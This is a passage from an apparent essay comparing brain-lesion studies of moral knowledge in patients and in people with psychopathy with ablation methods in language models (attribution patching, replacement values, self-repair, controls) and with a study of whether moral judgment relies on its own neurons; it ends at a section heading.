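The ventromedial patients had trouble matching drawings that expressed the same emotion and choosing the missing panel of a cartoon strip. They did not differ significantly from healthy people in predicting what would happen next, the only one of the four subtests that EVR had taken. They also performed normally in interpreting a spoken phrase in different situations, perhaps because they could use words to make up for what they had lost.

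Recognising an emotion in a drawing is a different skill from judging an act, but a person who doesn't notice that someone is upset may not notice that there is anything to judge. Readers of a written case learn from the text who was hurt and what everyone intended, whereas in real life people have to find this out themselves. EVR's scores are therefore good evidence that he could reason about moral problems that were described to him, but weaker evidence that he could recognise them on his own.

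### Damage in infancy

EVR had decades to learn social rules before his injury. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a 2020 review, discusses two patients whose brains were damaged before they could learn those rules. Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa had described both patients in 1999. A vehicle ran over Subject A when she was 15 months old. Surgeons removed a tumour from Subject B's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable, middle-class homes, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

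Subject A stopped responding to punishment at about age three. As a teenager she stole from her family, shoplifted and lied constantly, and she later neglected her baby. Subject B's problems became serious after he left school. He ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. Neither showed guilt. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood, and both subjects behaved worse than those patients.

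Anderson and colleagues tested them at ages 20 and 23. Some of their scores appear below as percentiles, where 50 is the middle of the normal population.

| Test | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 37 | 63 |
| Mental arithmetic | 37 | 63 |
| Reading | 86 | 63 |
| Recall of a word list after 30 minutes | 99 | 68 |
| Wisconsin cards, errors from repeating an old rule | 1 | 88 |
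| Tower of Hanoi, last of five attempts | 1 | 1 |

Their knowledge, arithmetic, reading and memory were normal, but their moral reasoning was not. In the same kind of interview in which EVR had scored so well, both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also thought of few solutions to conflicts between people and gave little thought to how a decision would affect others.

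In this case, knowledge of values was impaired while much of general capability was spared. Of the cases considered here, this single dissociation bears most directly on whether the two can be separated, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

The patients' general capability was not completely spared. Both did very badly at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves, and Subject A also failed to change rules in the card test. Perhaps a general difficulty with planning or with learning from feedback held back their moral reasoning, in which case the damage did not affect morality in particular. But Subject B did well on the card test and still reasoned poorly about moral problems, so trouble with changing rules can't be the whole explanation.

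The interview also scores the reasons people give, so a person who knows that theft is wrong can score low by giving a childish reason. Both patients made clumsy attempts to hide what they had done, which suggests that they knew other people would object. The study compared only two patients with seven healthy people. Anderson and colleagues also did not test the gap between each patient's moral and general scores, which the later criteria for single cases require.

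A study led by Bradley Taber-Thomas partly answers the objection about reasons, because it measured which acts people accepted. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports that people with early damage endorsed significantly more self-serving acts that broke moral rules or hurt others. One of them thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts, as healthy people do.

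### Learning values and using them

The early and late patients shared an important problem. Anderson and colleagues gave both groups a gambling game in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay $100 per card but cost $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 per card but cost $250 in penalties for every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy people learn to prefer the decks with smaller payments. They also start to sweat slightly before taking a risky card, which electrodes on the skin can detect.

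Both groups of patients kept choosing the losing decks, and neither showed this warning reaction. The two patients with early damage reacted normally to a sudden loud noise, so their bodies could produce the response, but they could not develop it in anticipation of a loss.

Anderson and colleagues proposed an explanation that fits both groups. Children may learn moral rules partly through their emotional reactions to reward and punishment. Damage that removes those reactions in infancy would therefore keep a child from learning the rules properly. A patient who loses them in adulthood still remembers the rules and can state them in a quiet room, but has trouble using them under the pressures of real life. On this account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for learning values and acting on them, but matters much less for recalling them.

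Another possible explanation is that adult patients keep their moral knowledge because they have practised the rules of social life for decades, even if some of that knowledge depended on the damaged tissue. In Bullinaria's simulations, frequent training made items more resistant to damage. Unlike the previous explanation, this one predicts that adults with larger lesions in the same region will begin to lose moral knowledge, starting with the rules they used least.

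The age at which damage occurs matters as much as its location. McClelland and Lupyan's networks showed that deficits arising during learning do not require separate modules. Removing part of a language model after training resembles EVR's injury, which happened in adulthood. Even if the model's moral judgments survive, the missing part might have been necessary for learning them.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* also cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. If that holds when the location of the damage and the tests are the same, patients with earlier damage would do better on general ability and those with later damage would do better on moral reasoning. This crossover would not show that the adult brain has separate parts for the two abilities, because the damage would differ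 in its timing and its effects on development.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. It develops early in life. Anderson and colleagues thought their two patients resembled people with psychopathy, although the patients' aggression was more impulsive. Unlike the patients, people with psychopathy have no known brain injury. Psychologists also find milder forms of these traits throughout the population, so they can study them in people without a diagnosis.

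Clinicians have long described psychopaths as intelligent people who can tell right from wrong and do wrong anyway. Their moral knowledge would then be separate from their conduct, as in EVR and in fine-tuned language models whose moral knowledge is better than their behavior. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) looked for this separation in 102 French university students, 91 of them women. The students read ten dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. In one, they could divert deadly fumes from 53 hospital patients to a room where one patient was asleep. For each dilemma, they said whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it.

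Students who scored higher on the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person. Each ten extra points on this scale raised the odds by about 49%. The same traits did not significantly predict whether the students found the sacrifice acceptable.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Tassy and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two questions. Their published figures imply a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two answers as independent, but the same students answered both questions, so a paired test might give a clearer result. The "choice" was also only an answer on paper. EVR gave ordinary answers when Damasio's team asked whether he would steal, so what people say they would do can be a poor guide to what they do.

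Tassy and colleagues had earlier found roughly the reverse. When they temporarily disrupted activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex, people's judgments of moral dilemmas changed but their choices did not. The two studies suggest a double dissociation between judging an act and choosing it, although one involved a brief disruption and the other a lasting personality trait. Neither is evidence about whether moral judgment can be separated from general capability.

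### Do psychopathic traits change moral judgment?

Other researchers have found that psychopathic traits do affect judgment. Much of this work also uses dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, which are hard to interpret. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that a person may accept the sacrifice because they care a great deal about saving lives or because they care little about killing. Saving more people also usually requires acting, so a person who simply prefers not to act will seem to be following a moral rule.

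Gawronski and Ng separate these possibilities by using four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a student has caught a contagious virus, and a hospital director has to decide what to do. The action would kill the student in some versions and save her in others. The virus also varies between being deadly to other people and only giving them stomach cramps. Answers to all four versions show how much a person responds to consequences, how much they respond to moral norms, and how much they just prefer to do nothing.

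*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* applied this method to 869 Chinese participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The correlation between psychopathic traits and judgments in traditional dilemmas was only 0.12, so the traits accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in those judgments. It is also unclear whether lower sensitivity to norms is a loss of knowledge, because someone who knows a norm but gives it little weight would answer the same way.

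Psychopathy's effect on moral judgments may depend on the kind of harm. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found frightening statements more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35. Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to how much importance people gave to harm in a separate questionnaire. Two further studies used scenarios that separated fear from physical harm. Across all three studies, psychopathy impaired judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about causing physical harm. People with psychopathic traits might therefore have a gap in moral knowledge that tests about killing and injury would miss.

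In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. This makes it unlikely that psychopathic people in general lack moral knowledge, but it is also evidence that their judgment is not completely normal. The average could still hide a few people with severe deficits, or a larger deficit in a narrow area such as fear.

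Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, cite earlier work that attributed the poorer moral reasoning of highly psychopathic people entirely to differences in IQ. If that is right, these people had both poorer moral reasoning and lower general capability, so their scores are not evidence that the two can dissociate. Hauser and colleagues took intelligence into account in their analysis because the average IQ in their own sample of 60 male offenders was about 85.

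Hauser and colleagues also describe a pattern that resembles EVR's. People with psychopathic traits can usually work out what others think and feel when a task tells them to, but they do much worse when nothing prompts them. A moral questionnaire is such a prompt, so it may measure what they can do on request and overestimate how much they use that ability unprompted.

### Moral judgment without general ability

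The reverse pattern would be a person with a serious intellectual impairment whose moral judgment was normal. There is little good evidence for this pattern, and some evidence suggests that people with such impairments have impaired moral judgment too.

Children with intellectual disabilities lag behind other children in moral reasoning, according to research cited in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*. This could be because moral reasoning depends on general ability, or because the children understand more than they can explain, since tests of moral reasoning often ask people to justify their answers in words. Verbal tests may overestimate the moral abilities of articulate patients such as EVR and underestimate those of people who have trouble with language.

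Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1, severely damages memory and seems to affect moral judgment too. In *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?*, patients judged the acts in moral dilemmas to be less wrong than healthy people did, and gave less mature reasons. But patients also often have trouble understanding other people's thoughts, as Oudman, van Stigt Thans and colleagues (2020) note in *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome*, so their memory problems may not be the reason for their moral ones.

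*Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reports that autistic children can make basic moral judgments and tell moral rules from conventions. But Margoni and Surian think the children may do this by relying more on an act's consequences than on the person's intention. Both methods give the same answer when someone means to hurt another person and succeeds, so accidents and failed attempts, where intention and outcome differ, are better tests. Difficulty understanding other minds is not a general intellectual impairment, so even if these children's moral judgment were entirely normal, they would not provide the missing pattern of moral judgment spared despite such an impairment.

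A fairer test would use adults who had lost a narrower ability, such as arithmetic, but could still understand a story. The two groups would form a double dissociation if these adults judged accidents and failed attempts normally, while patients with early ventromedial damage misjudged them but could still calculate.

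## How lesions are made in a language model

An experimenter can try to make a language model lose arithmetic but keep the ability to follow a story, which neurologists can't do with a patient. The experimenter has to choose which parts of the model to damage and what to replace them with, and a poor choice of either can create a false dissociation or hide a real one.

### Finding the neurons that matter

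The most direct way to find out whether a neuron matters for moral judgment is to change its activation and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers often replace the activation with the one the neuron has on a second text, which differs from the original just enough to have the opposite answer. This method, called activation patching, needs a separate run for each neuron and pair of texts, which is too slow for a model with millions of neurons.

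Attribution patching is a faster estimate. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains, it needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each weight affects the error. Every neuron *i* then gets a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{twin}}\right)\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

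Here *z* is the neuron's activation, and *L*, the task measure, is how much more likely the model is to give the original text's answer than the twin's. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which *L* rises as the neuron's activation increases slightly. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two texts and the difference affects the answer.

Suppose the original text is "Mia found a lost wallet and kept it", and the twin has "returned" instead of "kept". The model has to answer "immoral" or "moral". A logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability, and *L* is the logit of "immoral" minus the logit of "moral". The figures below are invented.

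| Neuron | Activation for "kept" | Activation for "returned" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A is the best candidate. Neuron B responds strongly to the change of verb but has little effect on the answer. Neuron C has a large effect on the answer but scores zero because it is equally active for both texts. It might be part of what the model needs to judge any act. Attribution patching finds neurons that distinguish these wrong acts from these right ones, but it can miss others that moral judgment requires.

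A high score doesn't make A a moral neuron either, because the two texts also differ in who ends up with the wallet. Researchers add up the scores over many pairs so that accidental differences tend to cancel out. Han and colleagues had 2,000 pairs for their moral judgment task. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

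One of the moral pairs matches a story about someone who lets a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake with a story about someone who refuses to lie for a friend. The two stories differ in much more than whether the act is wrong. If the wrong acts in such a set are usually more unpleasant to read about, neurons that track unpleasantness will also score highly, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't fix this.

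The score is also only an estimate, because it assumes that the gradient stays the same while the activation moves all the way from one value to the other. If the activation moves by δ, the main error is

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z_i^2}$$

Replacing neuron A's value with its value from the twin changes it by −1.5, so the estimated change in *L* is −0.6. If the second derivative is 0.4, the correction is +0.45, so the true change is closer to −0.15 and the estimate is four times too large.

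Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this error to the layers after the neuron. In three model families, the second derivative for the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the value expected from the neuron's own curve, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Researchers therefore can't identify an unreliable score by examining the neuron alone. Zhang and Wang divide the correction by the estimate (0.75 for neuron A) and correct the neurons with a high ratio. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in a model with 8 billion parameters.

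Most of the error can come from a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Attention is a particular problem. If one token takes almost nothing from another, a small change in the attention score makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), an attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Attribution patching can't detect the effect of such a large change. It is useful for shortlisting neurons, but researchers still have to damage them to find out whether they matter.

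### Choosing a replacement value

In an ablation, the experimenter overrides the activations of the chosen neurons while the model runs. The new value can be zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its value on the twin. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. If *m* is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the original and the twin, then replacing its activation with a value *v* gives a dose of

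$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{z^{\text{twin}} - z^{\text{original}}}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, and a dose of −1 gives it the twin's value. At zero, its activation favours neither text. If neuron A's average over many texts is 1.1, the options look like this:

| Replacement | New activation | Dose | Estimated change in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.36 |
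| Value from the twin | 0.5 | −1 | −0.60 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 | −0.80 |

Using the twin's value keeps each neuron within its normal range, but it can also introduce the wrong answer. If an experimenter does this to thousands of neurons at once, the model receives evidence that Mia returned the wallet, even though she kept it in the prompt. It may then answer "moral" without having lost any knowledge of right and wrong.

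Han and colleagues used this method for their main results and acknowledge that the swapped values are "actively misleading". When they compared the methods in one model, lesions chosen with one formal reasoning task reduced accuracy on the others by 32.9 points with the twin's values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For social reasoning, which includes moral judgment, the drops were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points. All three methods did more damage within an area than outside it, so the selectivity did not depend on misleading the model, although most of the effect's size did. Accuracy well below chance suggests that a lesion has misled the model, because a model that has only lost information should fall towards 50% on a question with two possible answers.

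Setting a neuron to zero is neutral only if its activations on the two texts are centred on zero. For neuron A, zero is further from the original value than the twin's value is. For a neuron with the opposite pattern, 0.5 for "kept" and 2.0 for "returned", the dose would be +1.67, so zeroing it would strengthen the evidence that Mia kept the wallet.

Replacing outputs with zeros or averages can also put a network in a state that no text would produce, which is why the formal method in *AtP* (2024) excludes both. Normalisation is part of the cause. The blocks in a model add their outputs to a running total, and the model divides this total by its overall size before computing the logits. Removing one output often makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies the remaining outputs.

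Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by ablating an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block. On the tokens where the head contributed most, zeroing its output shrank the total every time. Replacing the output with the head's average shrank the total 98.75% of the time, and replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text did so 90.66% of the time. Zeroing another head could even raise the logit of the correct next token when that head had been raising it.

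Averages are safer replacement values, but Ahmad and colleagues found that they are neutral only over a balanced set of pairs. When a neuron's activations on the two texts in a pair are close together, even a small departure from the midpoint is a large dose, and doses in their data reached a magnitude of 5.1. If the replacement value comes from a randomly chosen item of the same task, that item has the same answer as the original about half the time, and the lesion does almost nothing. Otherwise, the lesion acts like a full swap.

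An experimenter can also damage the weights, which is closer to a permanent injury. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set a random 25% to 100% of the weights in one part of a layer to zero. They then scored the model's writing for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Setting the weights to their average instead gave similar results. They still regard such lesions as a stress test, because the damaged model may enter states unlike any that occurred in training.

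### Removing a direction

Ablating a few neurons may leave a property such as harmfulness mostly in place, so experimenters sometimes remove its direction instead. One common way to find this direction is to subtract the average activity on harmless texts from the average activity on harmful ones. If *v* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the model's activity at some point, the experimenter replaces *h* with

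$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose there are only two units, *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of *v* in *h* is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times *v* from *h* leaves (1.44, −1.08), which contains none of *v*. Both units have changed, but the amount of any direction at right angles to *v* has not.

The direction will include whatever else differed between the two sets of texts, such as violent vocabulary. Removing it also sets its amount to zero, which may be an unusual value, as it may be for a single neuron. But removal has the advantage of being closer to a pure loss of information than swapping in values from a twin, if later parts of the network respond in proportion to the direction. Ahmad and colleagues show that, in that case, setting the direction to the same value for every text can erase the difference between harmful and harmless texts but can't reverse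 it.

### Testing on the items that chose the neurons

Suppose an experimenter selects the neurons with the highest scores on 200 moral items, ablates them, and finds that the model now fails those items but can still do arithmetic. Much of this result follows from the selection, because the experimenter chose the neurons for their effect on those 200 answers, including any effects specific to the wording, and not for their effect on arithmetic. Testing on new items from the same template only partly solves the problem, since some of the neurons may be specific to the template.

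Han and colleagues therefore never tested a lesion on the task they had used to choose its neurons. For neurons chosen with moral judgment, the most similar remaining task is judging whether an act is socially appropriate. In both tasks, the prompt includes two solved examples before the new case, so a lesion that damaged the model's handling of that format could affect both. But seven of the tasks about physical events use the same format, so this kind of damage should impair them too.

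An experimenter might also remove from the moral list every neuron that scores highly on arithmetic. This is a sensible way to make a selective lesion, but if the model can still solve those same arithmetic problems afterward, that is no longer a discovery, because the neurons were chosen to spare that ability. To look for a double dissociation, researchers have to choose one set of neurons using moral items and another using arithmetic items, then test each lesion on new moral and arithmetic items.

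### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a well-tested selective lesion doesn't establish that a system is modular, with separate parts for separate functions. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors, damaged them one at a time, and checked after each lesion whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

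Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. Damaging most of the others made no difference. A neuropsychologist could pair a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong with one needed only for Space Invaders and report a perfect double dissociation.

However, the chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none is specific to Donkey Kong. One game presumably needed an operation at the start that the others didn't. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialisation "grossly misleading" and think it is unlikely to extend to other games.

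A neuron in a language model may be similar. If ablating it changes the model's verdict on the wallet but not its sums, the neuron might track who has which object, which sums don't require. An experimenter could check by asking the damaged model where the wallet is. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers can come closer to that control with a language model by writing pairs of questions that need the same facts but differ in whether they ask for a moral judgment.

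The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which may have sent false signals to the rest of the chip, much as a twin's values can in a language model. The chip also has little redundancy, since 44% of its transistors were each needed to run every game. Language models are much more robust. When Roll and colleagues disabled parts of a single layer in a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms.

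### When later layers compensate

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage only takes something away. It can fail in an ablated language model, even though the model can't relearn a skill as a patient might. Damage to one layer changes the inputs to later layers, whose outputs can then make up for some of the loss within the same run. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers compensates for ablation, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated the attention block in one layer, a later attention block often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though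 its training had not switched off random units, a common practice that some researchers had suspected was the reason models learn to compensate.

A year later, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the network made up more than the head had contributed. They attributed possibly 30% of the self-repair to normalisation.

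Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a lesion can badly underestimate a part's importance. GPT-2 has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads normally help to produce "Mary". Ablating all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight back-up heads, and ablating these as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

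Back-ups like these can go undetected in an undamaged model, because a head that does nothing until another fails looks the same as an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues find them by ablating the main heads and then checking which other heads have become more important.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything has to switch on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later neurons worked against the correct verdict even in the undamaged model, roughly in proportion to the signal from the main ones:

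$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

*E* is a later neuron's contribution to the correct verdict, λ is the dose given to the main neurons, and γ is negative for a neuron that works against them. Weakening the main signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They accept that true back-ups may exist elsewhere.

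If they are right, self-repair is less of a threat to subtractivity, because the rest of the network still works by the same rule. Either way, self-repair remains a practical problem, because damage to a part that two abilities share can spare the one that has a back-up, as in Chater's example of the injured hand. Researchers who find an ability spared should therefore look for parts that have become more important since the lesion, and ablate those too.

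### Repeating the lesion in other models

Universality, the assumption that all healthy minds have the same structure, is easier to test in language models than in people. Training gives each model its own arrangement of neurons, so researchers can't apply a list of neurons from one model to an unrelated one. They can, however, choose neurons afresh in each model and repeat the rest of the procedure. Han and colleagues did this in six models from four families and found similar patterns of damage in all of them. These models share a general design and learned from similar kinds of text, so the result may not hold for a very different kind of system.

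The same dose can affect different models very differently. Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers of the 7-billion-parameter model at once to produce clear symptoms. Among the models with about a billion parameters, those post-trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, but a similar mix of them. An experimenter who gave a base model and its post-trained version the same lesion, and tested only moral judgment, could wrongly conclude that post-training had protected the model's values in particular, when it had made the model more resistant to damage in general.

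### Controls

Random lesions used as a baseline should be well matched to the real one. Most neurons have little effect on any one task, so removing 2,000 at random may do almost nothing, and any important set will then stand out by comparison. The random neurons should at least come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the model's output. Their method ranked a true back-up head above another head about 94% of the time after they ablated the real set, but only about 40% of the time after they ablated the matched sets.

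Researchers also need to vary the dose, since a single lesion size can give a misleading impression. In one model, Han and colleagues compared lesions of different sizes:

| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the same area | Loss on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

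The smallest lesion did about 13 times as much damage inside the area as outside it, while the largest did only 2.6 times as much. Testing several lesion sizes also helps researchers detect a resource artefact, in which one ability merely starts to fail earlier than the other.

The tasks should be equally difficult before the lesion. Han and colleagues came close to this, with average accuracy between 81% and 85% in each of their four areas. But a model may be equally accurate on moral items and sums while preferring the right answer strongly on every moral item and only slightly on every sum. Even general damage would then affect the sums first, as it did the items nearest the threshold in Bullinaria's networks. Researchers can check for this by comparing the size of the preference, *L*, as well as the number of correct answers.

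Accuracy can also understate the damage from a lesion when scores are close to 100% or to chance. If a test contains only items that the undamaged model gets right, a mild lesion may weaken every answer without changing any, so accuracy stays at 100%. Guessing can hide damage at the low end. Suppose a lesion reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 55% on moral questions with two possible answers, and from 90% to 20% on sums for which it must produce the answer itself. Guessing would give 50% on the moral questions and almost nothing on the sums. The model has therefore lost about 88% of its above-chance accuracy on moral questions and 78% on arithmetic, although the raw drop is twice as large for arithmetic.

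## Whether moral judgment has its own neurons

If moral judgment depends on neurons that other abilities do not need, ablating those neurons should impair moral judgment and spare everything else. Han and colleagues ran an experiment that could show this, because two of their 46 tasks ask a model to judge whether an act is acceptable. They wanted to know, more broadly, whether language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which draw on different networks in the human brain, also draw on different neurons in a language model.

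### The tasks

Eight of the tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), and nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float. The other nine are social. Each task uses pairs of texts with opposite answers.

| Social task | First text | Second text | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | Ali won a competition | Ali lost it | Joyful, sad |
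| Social emotions | Ali praised Wei in front of the class | Ali shamed Wei | Proud, ashamed |
| Emotions, with solved examples | Nobody came to Mei's party | Mei saw the northern lights | Sadness, joy |
| Beliefs | Ali sees a candle inside the bakery | Ali sees it outside | Ali believes it is in the bakery, Ali doubts it |
| Goals | Ali goes to the gym every day | Ali goes to the library | To exercise, to study |
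| Interactions | Ali makes Wei feel worse | Ali makes Wei feel better | Coercing, helping |
| Roles | Ali gives Wei orders | Ali gets orders from Wei | Boss, subordinate |
| Appropriateness | Luca opened a sibling's package | Luca gave a friend space | Inappropriate, appropriate |
| Moral judgment | Ali let a colleague take the blame | Ali refused to lie for a friend | Immoral, moral |

The last two are the norm tasks. Their cases are clear, which suits a lesion study, but they require little understanding of other minds. Luca and Ali evidently know what they are doing, so the model doesn't have to work out what anyone believed, as it would have to for the nurse who injected a mislabelled drug.

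The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and had all been post-trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues ablated each task's top 0.1% of neurons, using values from the twin texts, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks, which gives 2,070 combinations of ablation and test task.

### Losses inside and outside each area

On average, a lesion lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-area combinations. If the four areas were weighted equally, the average same-area drop would be about 19 points.

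| Area | Loss on its tasks from its own lesions | Loss on other areas' tasks from its lesions | Loss on its tasks from other areas' lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Social lesions damaged other social tasks about four times as much as tasks in other areas, but the damage was small in both cases. Han and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences by shuffling the labels that assigned tasks to areas and recalculating. Both comparisons were significant for the other three areas, but neither was for social reasoning, where the gap between 7.9 and 2.0 had a *p*-value of 0.074 and the gap between 7.9 and 3.7 had a *p*-value of 0.146.

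The gap between 7.9 and 3.7 matters most for a double dissociation because it compares the effects of different lesions on the same tasks, which a test for a crossover must do. The claim that social reasoning has its own neurons therefore depends on the weakest result in the table. But with only nine social tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference, so the result isn't strong evidence against the claim either. In one model, the researchers repeated the comparison with milder replacement values and found a significant but tiny difference. With averages as the replacement values, social tasks lost 1.9 points from social lesions and 1.0 from the others.

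Han and colleagues do not report the losses for each pair of areas, but their averages put limits on them. Suppose formal reasoning lesions caused the entire drop in social task scores from lesions in other areas. They make up 180 of the 333 combinations behind the 3.72-point average, so they would have lowered social scores by an average of 3.72 × 333 ÷ 180, or 6.9 points. The true figure could be higher only if some of the other lesions improved social scores. The same calculation gives the other limits below.

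| Lesion chosen with | Loss on language | Loss on formal reasoning | Loss on social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 20.4 | at most 0.9 | at most 1.9 |
| Formal reasoning tasks | at most 0.7 | 32.0 | at most 6.9 |
| Social reasoning tasks | at most 1.6 | at most 3.7 | 7.9 |

Language and formal reasoning clearly form a double dissociation. So do language and social reasoning, if the 7.9 points are reliable. Formal and social reasoning also show this pattern, but the margin on social tasks is only one point in the worst case.

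On these figures, formal lesions lowered social scores less than social lesions did, even though they did far more damage overall. This crossover is narrow, but it helps to rule out a resource artefact, in which formal lesions are just more severe injuries to one shared resource. If they were, they should have lowered social scores at least as much as the social lesions did.

Ablating language neurons affected the models' writing differently from ablating physical reasoning neurons. When asked about a rubber band left in a hot car, a model with ablated language neurons made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When its physical reasoning neurons were ablated instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. This demonstration required a much larger lesion, the top 5% of neurons, and there was no equivalent demonstration for moral judgment.

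The social effect may be small partly because of the choice of tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are variants of either adding and subtracting or multiplying and dividing, using two or three numbers written as digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". Neurons that matter for one variant will matter for the others. The social tasks have less in common, since working out who is whose boss is not much like working out who is sad. The 32.0 and 7.9 points therefore partly measure how similar the tasks in each area are.

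### The two norm tasks

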